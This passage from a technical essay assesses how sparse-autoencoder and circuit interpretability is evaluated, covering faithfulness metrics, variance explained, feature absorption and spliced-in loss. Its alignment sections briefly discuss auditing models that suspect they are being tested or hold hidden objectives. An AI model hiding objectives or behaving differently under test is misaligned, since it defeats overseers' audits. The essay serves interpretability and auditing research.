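Researchers have to choose Sim, P and S, and these choices can decide the result. One of Geiger and colleagues' examples is a model that adds any two whole numbers, approximated by a model that adds only multiples of 10. The approximation is off by 10 whenever the last digits carry, which happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of last digits, so the average error is 4.5. If S took the worst case instead of the average, the error would be 10, and if P contained only multiples of 10, it would be 0. Geiger and colleagues want this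 flexibility because the right metric depends on the situation. They suggest that, for safety, some inputs may need a perfectly faithful interpretation while others matter less. But readers can't interpret a faithfulness of 0.9 without knowing all three choices.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi add four conditions that an explanation must meet to count as a valid mechanistic explanation at all:

- Model-level: it concerns the network, and not the sampling method, tools or other software around it.
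- Ontic: it refers to things that really exist in the model, and not to idealisations that merely help people predict it.
- Causal-mechanistic: it traces an unbroken chain of causes from input to output. A correlation, a general law or a statement of purpose is not enough.
- Falsifiable: it yields predictions that a test could contradict.

An explanation can meet these conditions and still be false. The detector account names real units, gives a complete causal chain and makes a testable prediction, but a single swap refutes that prediction. The ontic condition is the hardest for SAE explanations to meet, because a latent may not correspond to anything in the model.

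### Is there only one faithful explanation?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition depends on a single target, the idealised account of the model in terms of its own learned structures. They argue that this account is unique, but in practice researchers have trouble agreeing on it. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) begins with a case in which two research teams proposed mechanisms for the same model that both looked valid but contradicted each other.

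Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such conflicts in networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR. Then they tested every circuit with the rest of the network removed and found 85 that gave the right answer on every test. For each circuit, they found an average of about 536 ways to read its units as logic gates that were consistent with how the units respond. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for places where the network might implement them. They found 159 placements with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

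Increasing the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations per network from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but the effect levelled off after four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

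The circuit counts are less alarming than they look, because 85 overlapping parts could each do the task alone without the whole network relying on each of them. Méloux and colleagues also count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different units. The 159 placements are harder to dismiss, because they got a perfect score on a test of internal causes. They show that a perfect score on this test cannot identify a single mechanism, though the network may still have one.

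Preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one in these experiments. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria, under which an explanation must account for every state of the network and give a causal justification for whatever it leaves out. Researchers could also stop requiring a unique explanation and require only one that lets them predict and control the network. Large language models may behave differently from these toy networks, but, as Méloux and colleagues say, someone would have to show why the problem disappears with scale.

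These experiments found many answers to the same question. Miller and colleagues showed that small changes to a test can change the question itself. They re-examined a well-known circuit in GPT-2, an early language model, that completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". Researchers test the circuit by ablating everything outside it (replacing those activations with uninformative values) and measuring how much of the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" remains. The original work reported that 87% remained.

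That figure depended on replacing the outputs of whole components with their averages over similar sentences. Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores when they replaced individual connections instead, and lower scores when they took the replacement values from one other sentence. Some combinations of these choices gave scores above 100% or below 0%. The score also depended on whether they averaged before or after dividing. Suppose the model's preference for the right name is 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 2. Dividing the averages gives 100%, but averaging the two ratios, 75% and 200%, gives 137.5%. Of the seven earlier studies that Miller and colleagues compared, no two used the same ablation method.

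They also tested tiny transformers compiled from known programs. In one of these, one connection carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Setting the connection to zero destroys this information, so by that test the connection belongs to the circuit, but replacing its value with the value from another input changes nothing, so by that test it doesn't. Three automatic search methods failed to recover the full circuit when the first test defined the correct answer, and recovered it perfectly when the second did. This ambiguity is less of a problem than the kind Méloux and colleagues found, because a researcher can resolve it by stating whether working out the positions is part of the task.

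### Grading the metrics

When metrics disagree, researchers need some way to decide which to believe. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, proposed diagnosticity, the probability that a metric ranks the more faithful of two explanations higher:

D(F) = P(u ≻_F v | u ≻ v)

Here u ≻ v means that explanation u is more faithful than v, and u ≻_F v means that the metric F ranks u higher. The explanations in this study assign an importance score to each word a text classifier reads. Chan and colleagues had no pairs in which they knew for certain which explanation was more faithful, so they paired explanations from established methods with random scores. They proved that if the random explanation is less faithful with probability above 1 − ε, the result is off by less than ε. A small ε is an assumption, though a reasonable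 one.

They tested six metrics with three datasets and two classifiers, using 8,000 pairs of explanations for each combination. The best metric was comprehensiveness, which measures how far the classifier's confidence falls when the top-ranked words are removed. It ranked the better explanation higher in about 77% of pairs for BERT, a transformer classifier. The worst metric, which checks only whether deleting the single top word changes the classification, did so in 8%. This is far below the 50% expected by chance because deleting one word seldom changes the classification, so the two explanations usually tie. On one film review, one metric ranked an explanation the best of four, while another ranked the same explanation the worst.

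Beating random scores is a weak test, since researchers normally have to choose between explanations that both look sensible. The comparison may also make comprehensiveness look better than it is. One of the established methods scores each word by deleting it and recording how far the classifier's confidence falls, which is very close to what comprehensiveness measures. Campbell and Fiske would attribute some of the agreement between the two to this shared method. Chan and colleagues suggest a better test for future work, using models such as linear regression that are simple enough for researchers to derive the faithful explanation.

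Even a metric that always ranked the better of two explanations higher would not show that the higher-ranked one is true, because both might be false. Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position* that causal claims also need a statement of their identification assumptions, which no score provides. The term comes from econometrics and means the conditions under which the data support a causal conclusion. For example, if amplifying an SAE latent changes what a model writes, then the latent's direction has an effect. To conclude that the model itself computes with that latent, a researcher must also assume that the SAE found the model's own units. Lin and Liu cite an experiment by Patrick Leask and colleagues that casts doubt on this assumption, since about a third of the latents in a larger SAE were absent from a smaller one trained on the same data.

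Lin and Liu audited ten interpretability papers and found none with a section on identification assumptions. Five used a metric such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without distinguishing the metric from the claim, and three more did so in part. In a second audit of 30 papers, two coders found the same problem in 19 or 26, depending on how their disagreements were settled, including all six SAE papers.

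This evidence supports the general complaint better than it supports the exact counts. A single coder judged the ten papers, which Lin and Liu had picked deliberately. The two coders of the larger audit agreed only weakly on whether papers disclosed their assumptions, with a kappa of 0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They also read only abstracts and publication details, so their finding that none of the 30 papers has a section on assumptions is weak evidence about the main texts. In any case, the remedy Lin and Liu propose requires little effort. Authors would say whether a claim is causal, list its assumptions, test at least one of them and explain what follows if it fails.

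### What each alignment use requires

To predict a model's behaviour on new inputs, an explanation must give the same outputs as the model on those inputs. The detector account of XOR would do this perfectly, because XOR has only four inputs and the account is right about all of them. Nobody can check every input to a language model, so an explanation that matches the model on the tested inputs may fail on others. Knowing the real mechanism is useful here because it gives a reason to extrapolate beyond the tested inputs.

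Removing an unwanted behavior requires knowing the correct causal role of some part of the model, but not the full mechanism. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that a rougher explanation may be enough for steering. Non-uniqueness is still a practical problem, because if several circuits can each produce the behavior, disabling one may leave the others working.

Variance explained comes closest to measuring whether information is preserved, but detecting that a model suspects a test requires more than that. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, drawing on work by Harding, say that an activation represents something only if it carries the information, the model uses that information, and a researcher can make the model err by inserting it where it does not belong. To apply the last criterion to test awareness, a researcher could copy the supposed state from a safety test into an ordinary conversation. If the state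 represents suspicion of a test, the model should start to behave as it does when it suspects one.

To identify a hidden objective, an auditor needs to know the causal role of a few parts, but clearing a model requires understanding the whole mechanism, at least on inputs where such an objective would be visible. An average over ordinary text is the wrong summary for clearing a model because it can hide errors on those inputs, just as testing only on multiples of 10 hides every error in the addition example. The auditor would need the explanation's worst-case error over inputs chosen to provoke a hidden objective, and some reason to think that no rival explanation that includes such an objective fits the evidence equally well.

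## What does variance explained leave out?

Variance explained weights each direction in activation space by how much activations vary along it, regardless of how the model uses that direction. A direction with little variance therefore counts for almost nothing, even if the model relies on it.

### The formula

variance explained = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

Here x is an activation, x̂ is its reconstruction, x̄ is the average activation, and E is the average over all tokens in the test text. The top of the fraction is the mean squared error, the average squared distance between an activation and its reconstruction. The bottom is the total variance, the average squared distance between an activation and the mean. A dictionary that always returned the mean would score 0, because its error would equal the total variance. A dictionary with a larger error scores below 0. Many papers report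 the fraction itself, called the fraction of variance unexplained.

Suppose that activations vary along three independent directions, with variances of 90, 9 and 1, for a total of 100. A dictionary that copies the first two directions perfectly and omits the third has a mean squared error of 1, so it explains 1 − 1/100 = 0.99 of the variance. If the third direction determines whether the model refuses a request, the dictionary is missing what a safety researcher most wanted to see. A dictionary that omits only the first direction scores 0.10, even if the model never uses that direction. Training has the same bias, because an SAE limited to two active latents reduces its error most by using them for the first two directions.

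### Small directions that matter

*Variance Is Not Importance*, a 2026 study of which parts of a model can be compressed, treats the importance of a direction as its variance multiplied by its sensitivity. Sensitivity is how much the output changes when the activation moves along that direction. Variance explained includes only the variance and leaves out the sensitivity.

In real models, a direction's variance can be a poor guide to how much it affects the output. After the third block of GPT-2, 2 of 768 dimensions hold 90% of the variance. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) reports that pushing GPT-2's activations along the eight directions of highest variance changed the output about a fifth as much as pushing them along eight random directions. Ordinary training can also put something the model depends on into a low-variance direction. In the networks studied in *Learned feature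 representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), features that were hard to compute took up less variance than easy ones, although the networks used both. Flipping the networks' answers also took much smaller interventions for the hard features than for the easy ones.

The most extreme case comes from massive activations, which are enormous values in a few coordinates at a few tokens. They can be much the same whatever the text is about, but they can put nearly all of the variance along a single direction, the first principal component. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, separated the unexplained variance along this direction from the unexplained variance everywhere else:

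U(total) = w · U(first) + (1 − w) · U(rest)

U is the fraction of variance unexplained, and w is the first component's share of the variance. SAEs reconstruct that component almost exactly, so the first term is close to zero, and U is roughly the unexplained fraction of the remaining variance multiplied by 1 − w. In Qwen-2.5-7B, an open language model, 1 − w is only about 0.001. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for that model explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the first component, where most information about the text would be.

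The effect is much smaller in some other models. Leaving out the first token of each text cuts the first component's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but barely changes it in Qwen. Some public SAEs are trained on normalised activations, which also reduces the problem. A researcher can easily check for it by reporting the score with the first component removed. This would not solve the problem for the refusal direction in the three-direction example, because the score would still be 0.90 without the first direction.

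### Two formulas with one name

Papers that report variance explained do not always calculate the same thing. Stefan Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher, pointed this out after comparing his own results with published ones and getting nonsensical results. The formula above adds up the errors and the deviations over all tokens before dividing, which gives a ratio of averages. Heimersheim found that SAEBench and SAELens, a widely used software library, instead divided at each token and then averaged, which gives an average of ratios.

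Suppose two tokens' activations have squared distances of 100 and 1 from the mean, and the SAE's squared errors on them are 10 and 0.9. The ratio of averages gives 1 − 10.9/101, or about 0.89. The average of ratios gives 0.50, because the unexplained fractions are 0.1 and 0.9, which average to 0.5. The poor reconstruction of the second token barely lowers the ratio of averages because that token is close to the mean. The average of ratios counts both tokens equally, but it can become extreme when an activation is so close to the mean that the formula divides by almost zero.

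For the SAEs Heimersheim plotted, the two scores were roughly proportional, so either formula would rank them similarly. Comparing scores from different papers can mislead, though, because the papers may use different formulas. He also mentions a third version that scores each coordinate separately and averages the results. If the three directions in the earlier example were coordinates, the dictionary that omits the refusal direction would score 0.67 instead of 0.99. The third version penalizes that omission more, but unlike the first two, it depends on which axes the model happens to use.

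### How sparsity can reward the wrong latents

Even a score of 1 does not show that the latents are right, because many dictionaries can produce the same reconstruction. Training for sparsity favours some of these dictionaries for reasons unrelated to how the model works.

The mildest case is feature splitting, in which a wider dictionary replaces one general latent with several specific ones. A latent for mathematics might become separate latents for algebra and geometry. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an SAE with one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L". They don't think this is necessarily a problem, since both latents are easy to identify and a researcher may even prefer the finer division. But variance explained cannot show whether the model represents these as one feature or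 two.

Feature absorption is worse because it makes a latent's apparent meaning false. Chanin and colleagues studied it by having Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, name the first letter of a word. They trained a linear probe for each letter and looked for the matching latents in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Gemma models. In one SAE, latent 6510 appeared to detect words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 penalises both false alarms and misses, and a perfect detector scores 1). Yet it did not fire on "short", even though the model could spell the word and the probe classified it correctly.

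Latent 1085, which fires on variants of the word "short", was active instead. Its direction was only slightly aligned with the probe's direction for S, about a fifth as much as latent 6510's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the S direction to the reconstruction. Zeroing latent 1085 reduced the model's preference for the letter S far more than zeroing any other latent. After Chanin and colleagues removed the S component from latent 1085, zeroing the latent no longer had a significant effect. The reconstruction therefore contained the fact that "short" starts with S, but in a latent that someone looking for first-letter information would probably not check.

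A small calculation shows why training tends to produce this arrangement. In one of their toy models, a parent feature P is present in 25% of inputs and a child feature C in 5%, and C never appears without P. For the calculation, each feature has strength 1.

| Input | Share of inputs | Correct dictionary | Absorbed dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| P alone | 20% | "P" latent fires | "P" latent fires |
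| P and C | 5% | "P" and "C" latents fire | only the "C" latent fires, and its direction is C + P |
| Average latent activity | | 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.30 | 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.25 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every input perfectly, so both have a variance explained of 1. The dictionary with absorption has the lower sparsity penalty, so training will produce that one. Chanin and colleagues proved that in this setting even partial absorption lowers the penalty without making the reconstruction less accurate.

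"A Is for Absorption" reports absorption in every SAE tested on a real language model, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries. Its count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the main latent is completely inactive and one other latent clearly takes over. Spelling is a narrow task, but many concepts include more specific ones, so a latent that seems to detect deception could fail to activate on one kind of deception that has its own latent.

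The third problem is a badly chosen sparsity level. In classical sparse recovery, the number of active components is an unknown property of the data, but for SAEs it is usually a design choice, as Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026) note in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*. If a model represents a certain number of features at a time, forcing the SAE to use fewer favors mixing them.

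Suppose that feature B is present 80% of the time that feature A is, that both have strength 1 and perpendicular directions, and that only one latent may fire. A latent that represents A alone misses B whenever B is present, so its average squared error is 0.8. A latent that represents A plus 0.8 of B has a squared error of 0.2² when B is present and 0.8² when it isn't, which averages 0.16. The mixed latent cuts the error by four-fifths, even though it merges two features that the model represents separately.

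*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed that an SAE with the wrong features can reconstruct better than the true dictionary at the same sparsity. It used a synthetic model with 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE trained with 11 active latents recovered the true features. An SAE trained with only 5 learned latents that mixed correlated features, and its mean squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true dictionary restricted to 5 active latents. A researcher who compared the two on the usual plot of sparsity against reconstruction would reject the true dictionary. In a smaller experiment, an SAE started at the correct solution, but with its sparsity set to 1.8 active latents instead of 2, training moved it away from that solution.

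Latents can also mix features that tend not to occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the hypothetical example of a French poetry latent that contains a negative component of the Harry Potter feature, because texts about one are rarely about the other. Having too many active latents also led to mixing, but many latents in the synthetic model stayed correct, whereas having too few corrupted all of them.

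It is less certain how far this applies to language models, because nobody knows their true number of active features, or whether there is one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for indirect signs of such a number in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. Latents overlapped much more when fewer than about 200 were active, and detection of known concepts peaked near the same number. Many public SAEs have fewer than 100 active latents. The overlap measure has a broad, flat minimum in some layers, so it is better for ruling out very low settings than for finding the right one.

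Delisle and Tan trained several SAEs on GPT-2 that differed only in their random starting point, and ranked each SAE's latents by how much removing them hurt the model's predictions. Only 6.4% of the top 50 latents in one SAE had a close match in another. Adding a penalty on the size of latent activity raised this to 94.9%. Sparsity and reconstruction error changed by less than 1%, so variance explained barely distinguished the two sets of SAEs. Latents that don't recur across runs can hardly all be the model's own features, although recurring doesn't prove that a latent is one.

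### The unexplained remainder

Researchers call the part of an activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct "dark matter", although *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that the literature uses the name for several different quantities. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models and found that the missing part has a good deal of structure. If it were random noise, a variance explained of 0.8 might already mean that an SAE had found everything worth finding.

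They fitted a linear map that predicts the SAE's error vector, x − x̂, from the original activation. It typically accounted for about half of the error, with a range of 15% to 72% across SAEs. The size of the error was even easier to predict, and a linear fit explained 70% to 95% of its variation from token to token. These results cannot be fully explained by SAEs returning a slightly shrunken copy of each activation, which would make the error proportional to the activation. The reconstructions were about 10% too short, but the predicted errors pointed in a clearly different direction from the activations.

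Engels and colleagues think that the linearly predictable part of the error includes features that the dictionary has not yet learned, and that the rest, the nonlinear part, mostly does not. To test this, they trained a new SAE on each part. The one trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the other, and its latents scored about five percentage points lower on an automated interpretability test. Both differences are small and come from a single original SAE.

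In middle layers, when sparsity was held constant, the nonlinear part stayed about the same size as dictionaries grew, while the linear part shrank. Larger SAEs also tended to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones. A better method of choosing the active latents reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5%, but barely reduced the nonlinear part. Gao and colleagues had already found that reconstruction error levels off above zero as dictionaries grow. They suggested that activations may contain a dense component that no sparse dictionary could capture, but the cause is still unknown.

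In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) narrowed the subject instead of enlarging the dictionary, training SAEs on Gemma 2 activations from 195,000 medical questions and answers. These SAEs explained 15 to 20% more variance than Gemma Scope's general SAEs, and their remaining error was smaller and harder to predict linearly. This supports the idea that some dark matter consists of ordinary features that a general dictionary has no room for. It also means that an SAE's variance explained depends on the text used to measure it.

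Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, looked for dark matter in combinations of latents. He trained an SAE on one layer of OpenLLaMA-3B, then trained a second network to predict the SAE's error from its latents. The second network reduced the error by 23%, and training both together reduced it by 41%. Claflin proposes that models store the relations between concepts separately from the concepts. However, linear terms made up 95.5% of the correction in the first experiment, and he accepts that a much larger SAE might learn some of these combinations as ordinary latents.

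### Scoring an SAE on what it was trained to do

SAE training minimises the squared error in the numerator of variance explained, and the text fixes the denominator. Apart from the sparsity constraint, training an SAE therefore maximises its variance explained, so a high score shows that the training worked. Scoring the SAE on new text rules out memorisation of the training data, but the score is still evidence only about reconstruction.

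Heimersheim asked whether a high score at least shows that activations are sums of sparse features, as the superposition hypothesis implies. He tried K-means clustering, which sorts activations into groups and replaces each one with the centre of its group. This also minimises squared error, but it doesn't break an activation into parts. With 4,096 or 16,384 clusters, it explained 72 to 87% of the variance in two layers of Pythia-70M, a very small language model. That was comparable to basic SAEs, though better SAEs often exceed 90%. Heimersheim considered the result evidence neither for nor against SAEs, which seems right. But it does show that explaining 80% of the variance is no reason to believe in sparse features, because a method that doesn't assume them can do the same.

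Changing the training objective also changes the ranking. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs trained to preserve the model's output. When both kinds degraded the model's predictions by a similar amount, the second kind reconstructed the direction of the activations significantly worse but needed fewer active latents. A researcher who judged the SAEs by reconstruction alone would penalise the second kind for not having been trained on that measure.

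### What a low score shows

Variance explained is much better at exposing an incomplete explanation than at confirming a complete one. If a reconstruction is far from the activation, the activation contains something the active latents do not account for, however those latents are interpreted. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Anthropic reported in 2024 that its SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance in a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, which left up to 35% unexplained. O'Neill and colleagues recall that the model could list every London borough, but the largest of these SAEs, with 34 million latents, had features for only about 60% of them.

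A low score for variance explained does not show that the latents are wrong. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiment, even the true dictionary had a large error when too few latents could fire. A low score also does not show that the part missing from the reconstruction affects the model's behaviour. Testing that requires putting the reconstruction back into the model.

Researchers could use this strength better by scoring only the latents they claim to understand. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) did so for an SAE that explained 99.7% of the activation variance on GPT-2-style name-completion prompts, at the position where the model chooses the next name. The fifteen latents interpreted as carrying information about names explained only 30.7%. The other latents may represent the place, the object or the grammar of the sentence, and may be irrelevant to the choice of name. But 30.7% is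 a fairer measure than 99.7% of how much of the activation anyone had explained.

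## What does the model's loss with reconstructed activations show?

Replacing a model's activations with their reconstructions tests whether the model uses what the reconstructions leave out. A researcher runs the language model on ordinary text, replaces each activation x at the SAE's layer with its reconstruction x̂, and lets the later layers continue from x̂. If x̂ lacks something those layers use, the model will predict the text less well.

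### From spliced-in loss to loss recovered

The prediction error is the cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. It is measured in nats. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and a probability of 0.05 gives 3.0. Spliced-in loss is this error averaged over all tokens of the test text. Delisle and Tan define the splice cost as the spliced-in loss minus the intact model's loss.

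A small splice cost shows that x̂ holds enough information, in a form the later layers can use, for the model to predict that text about as well as before, on average. It measures the reconstruction as a whole, not any single latent, because the later layers receive only the sum of the latents' contributions. In the earlier example of feature absorption, the correct dictionary and the absorbed one reconstruct every input identically, so they would have the same spliced-in loss.

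The claim also holds only for the test text. If the test were one fixed prompt, a researcher could store its activations and play them back without changing the loss.

Since a raw loss is hard to interpret, researchers usually rescale it:

loss recovered = (L_ablated − L_spliced) / (L_ablated − L_intact)

L_ablated is the loss when something uninformative replaces the activations. Suppose the intact model has a loss of 3.0 and the spliced model 3.2. If setting the activations to zero raises the loss to 12, the SAE recovers 8.8/9, or 97.8%, of the loss. If setting them to their average raises it only to 5, the same SAE recovers 1.8/2, or 90%.

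Zeroing the residual stream erases everything the earlier layers computed, so the loss becomes very large. Gao and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that even a very poor explanation can score well against this baseline. It is still in use, for example in *Aligned Training* (2026), which proposes a new way to train SAEs. At other sites, zeroing can make a high score hard to get. If zeroing one attention layer's output raised the loss only from 3.0 to 3.1, an SAE for that layer with a spliced-in loss of 3.02 would recover 80%, even though it raises the loss only a tenth as much as the SAE that recovered 97.8%. Percentages from different sites or papers are therefore hard to compare unless the raw losses are also given.

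### Lost performance as lost training compute

Gao and colleagues preferred to express the increase in loss as an equivalent reduction in training compute. A language model's loss falls fairly predictably as training compute increases, so one can estimate how much compute would train a model with the same loss as the spliced one. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.2. The SAE in the first example raises the loss by 0.2, so it reduces the model to the level of one trained with a tenth of the compute, even though it recovers 97.8% of the loss.

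The result for GPT-4 was similar. With the 16-million-latent SAE spliced in, GPT-4's loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of its pretraining compute, yet the same SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss against the zero baseline. These figures are for a 2024 SAE on a model that is now old, but the discrepancy should arise for any strong model, because further reductions in loss take more compute as models improve, while the zero-ablated loss stays very high.

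The conversion requires the losses of smaller models from the same family, which outsiders seldom have for a commercial model. Models with equal loss can also differ in ability. A damaged large model might reproduce facts that a small model never learned, yet fail at a task the small model does well.

### What an average hides

Suppose that splicing raises the loss by 5 nats on one token in a thousand and changes nothing else. The mean loss rises by 0.005 nats, and the loss recovered, measured against the zero baseline of 12, falls by less than 0.06 percentage points. But a rise of 5 nats divides a token's probability by about 148, so a token that had a 90% chance now has 0.6%. If those are the tokens on which the model pursues a hidden objective, an auditor could detect the damage by measuring the rise in loss on just those inputs, but would already have to know which inputs to measure.

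Improvements on some tokens can also cancel damage on others. If the model was confidently wrong about the next token, splicing may lower its loss there by making it less confident, although its behaviour has changed. A stricter measure is the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens:

KL = Σ p(t) ln( p(t) / q(t) )

Here p(t) and q(t) are the probabilities that the intact and spliced models give to token t. The KL divergence is never negative, so changes on different tokens cannot cancel. Suppose the intact model gives 0.5 to the correct token, 0.4 to "yes" and 0.1 to "no", and splicing swaps the last two probabilities. The loss is 0.69 before and after splicing, but the KL divergence is 0.42.

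Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, recommended KL divergence for this reason. A commenter replied that changes in the probabilities of tokens that did not come next may be noise that needs no explanation. This objection is reasonable for ordinary web text, but less so for safety work, where the main concern is often what the model might have said.

### Why SAE errors do more damage than random ones

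Gurnee's main experiment tested whether an SAE's errors change the model's predictions more than random errors of the same size. It used SAEs for the residual stream of GPT-2 and 2 million tokens of text. For each activation x, Gurnee picked a random point as far from x as the SAE's reconstruction x̂ was. Depending on the layer, splicing in the reconstructions changed the model's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as splicing in the random points, as measured by KL divergence. For SAEs trained on the outputs of attention layers, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

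Reconstructions tend to be shorter than the activations they copy, but shortening the original activations to match had almost no effect on the predictions. The damage therefore comes from the direction of the errors. The gap remained when Gurnee replaced the activation at a single token, so it doesn't depend on errors accumulating over many tokens. Many individual reconstructions did about as much damage as a random point, but many others did far more.

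One explanation is that SAEs systematically miss things the model uses. Another is that random errors are too mild a comparison. Gurnee considered a model that uses only 500 of its 1,000 dimensions, so that half of a random error's squared length lies in dimensions with no effect. For small errors, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the error's length. An SAE error entirely within the 500 useful dimensions would then raise KL divergence about twice as much as a random error of the same length, even if nothing else was wrong with it. If this explained a ratio of 4.5, the model would be using fewer than a quarter of its dimensions. A fairer control would draw the random errors from directions in which activations normally vary.

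A commenter suggested that the result might count in favour of SAEs. If later layers read activations along feature directions and filter out weak signals, they would filter out a random error, because it would be spread thinly over the features. An SAE that had found the true directions would make its errors along a few of them, and those errors would be strong enough to pass the filter. Gurnee answered that reconstructions should then nearly always do more damage than random points, and many did not.

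Later work found several sources of damage, so there may be no single explanation. Engels and colleagues had split the error into a linear function of the activation and a nonlinear remainder. They report that the nonlinear part caused a share of the loss increase proportional to its size, so neither part alone explains the damage.

Delisle and Tan traced some of the added loss to massive activations. On tokens that have them, standard SAEs for three of the models used about 63 of their 64 active latents for directions at least slightly aligned with the first principal component, leaving almost none for anything else. Removing that component before training and adding it back to the reconstruction reduced the loss added by splicing by up to 44% at the same sparsity. Variance explained was already close to 1 in the affected models, so it could hardly reflect the improvement.

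### Training on the model's output

An ordinary SAE is trained only to reconstruct activations, so its spliced-in loss is a partly independent check on it. End-to-end training removes that independence. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun and colleagues spliced the SAE into the model while training it, and minimised the KL divergence between the spliced model's output and the intact model's, plus a sparsity penalty. They kept the language model's weights fixed.

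At the same L0, the end-to-end SAEs raised the loss less than 45% as much as ordinary SAEs did. In one comparison on GPT-2, an end-to-end SAE with 27.5 active latents and an ordinary SAE with 69.4 each raised the loss by about 0.145 nats.

This is a large gain for anyone who wants a short description that preserves the model's predictions. But although the predictions were about equally good, the end-to-end SAE left the activations at every later layer much further from the intact model's than the ordinary SAE did. End-to-end SAEs with different random seeds also learned quite different features, whereas the ordinary SAEs in this study learned similar ones. Braun and colleagues concluded that the spliced model may compute its output differently from the intact model.

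For example, a model might predict "Paris" because it recalls that Paris is the capital of France, in a text that also mentions Paris earlier. A reconstruction could drop the recalled fact and strengthen a signal that makes later layers copy the earlier word. The prediction and the loss would be the same, but an explanation based on the reconstruction would be wrong about why the model predicted "Paris" and would fail on texts that don't mention Paris earlier.

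To prevent this, Braun and colleagues added a penalty for differences between the spliced and intact models' activations at later layers. The resulting SAE needed 36.8 active latents and raised the loss by 0.125. By the last layers its activations were about as close to the intact model's as the ordinary SAE's were, and its features were similar across seeds. They also answered the objection from Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target. They argued that interpretability should prefer explanations that account for more of a model's performance, so it makes sense to optimise for that directly. This is a good defence of the training method, but their results show why performance alone is not enough to judge an explanation.

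Much of the gain from training SAEs on the model's output is available without doing so from the start. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trained SAEs conventionally, then briefly fine-tuned them on a mixture of reconstruction error and KL divergence. This reduced the increase in loss from splicing in the reconstructions by 20 to 50%. Karvonen also trained a small adapter to adjust the output of an unchanged SAE, which achieved about 60% of the improvement from fine-tuning. The adapter receives only the reconstruction x̂, so it can't restore information that x̂ lacks. Some of the original loss increase must therefore have come from the form of the reconstruction, so a large increase doesn't prove that information is missing.

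*Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adapts the language model to the SAE instead, by training small changes to its weights. When those changes affect only the layers after the SAE, the latents and the reconstruction stay the same, yet the spliced-in loss falls. The score improves even though the explanation hasn't changed, which is a clear failure of discriminant validity. The adapted model also differs slightly from the one the researcher set out to explain.

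SAEs with similar losses can have quite different features. Karvonen found that SAEs trained end to end from the start had about the same loss as the briefly fine-tuned ones, but did notably worse on several SAEBench tests, including RAVEL and feature absorption. Their features may be worse, but Karvonen raises the possibility that they are more faithful to a tangled computation and score lower on the tests for that reason.

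### When variance explained and spliced-in loss disagree

Squared error and spliced-in loss usually move together when only the size of the dictionary changes. Gao and colleagues found a smooth relationship between the two for SAEs of different widths with the same sparsity. The relationship broke down when they changed the number of active latents after training. At equal squared error, their TopK SAEs also had a lower spliced-in loss than other designs.

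For a small error δ, the change in loss is approximately g · δ, where g lists how fast the loss rises along each direction. If there are two directions and g = (0.1, 2), an error of 3 along the first has a squared length of 9 but raises the loss by only 0.3. An error of 1 along the second has a squared length of 1 but raises the loss by 2. An SAE that makes the first error therefore explains less variance than one that makes the second, even though its loss is better.

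Karvonen produced such a disagreement by changing only the fine-tuning objective. Fine-tuning on KL divergence alone gave virtually the same loss on new text as the mixed objective, but a significantly worse squared error. *Beyond Redundancy* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller disagreement in a comparison of SAE designs on GPT-2 with equal computing budgets. On biomedical questions, the paper's own design had the lowest squared error in nearly every setting, but a TopK SAE recovered slightly more of the loss when four or fewer latents were active.

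The widest gap comes from a research log of February 2026, *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, which compared SAEs for two sizes of the Pythia language model. With eight active latents in a middle layer, the results were:

| | Pythia-70M | Pythia-410M |
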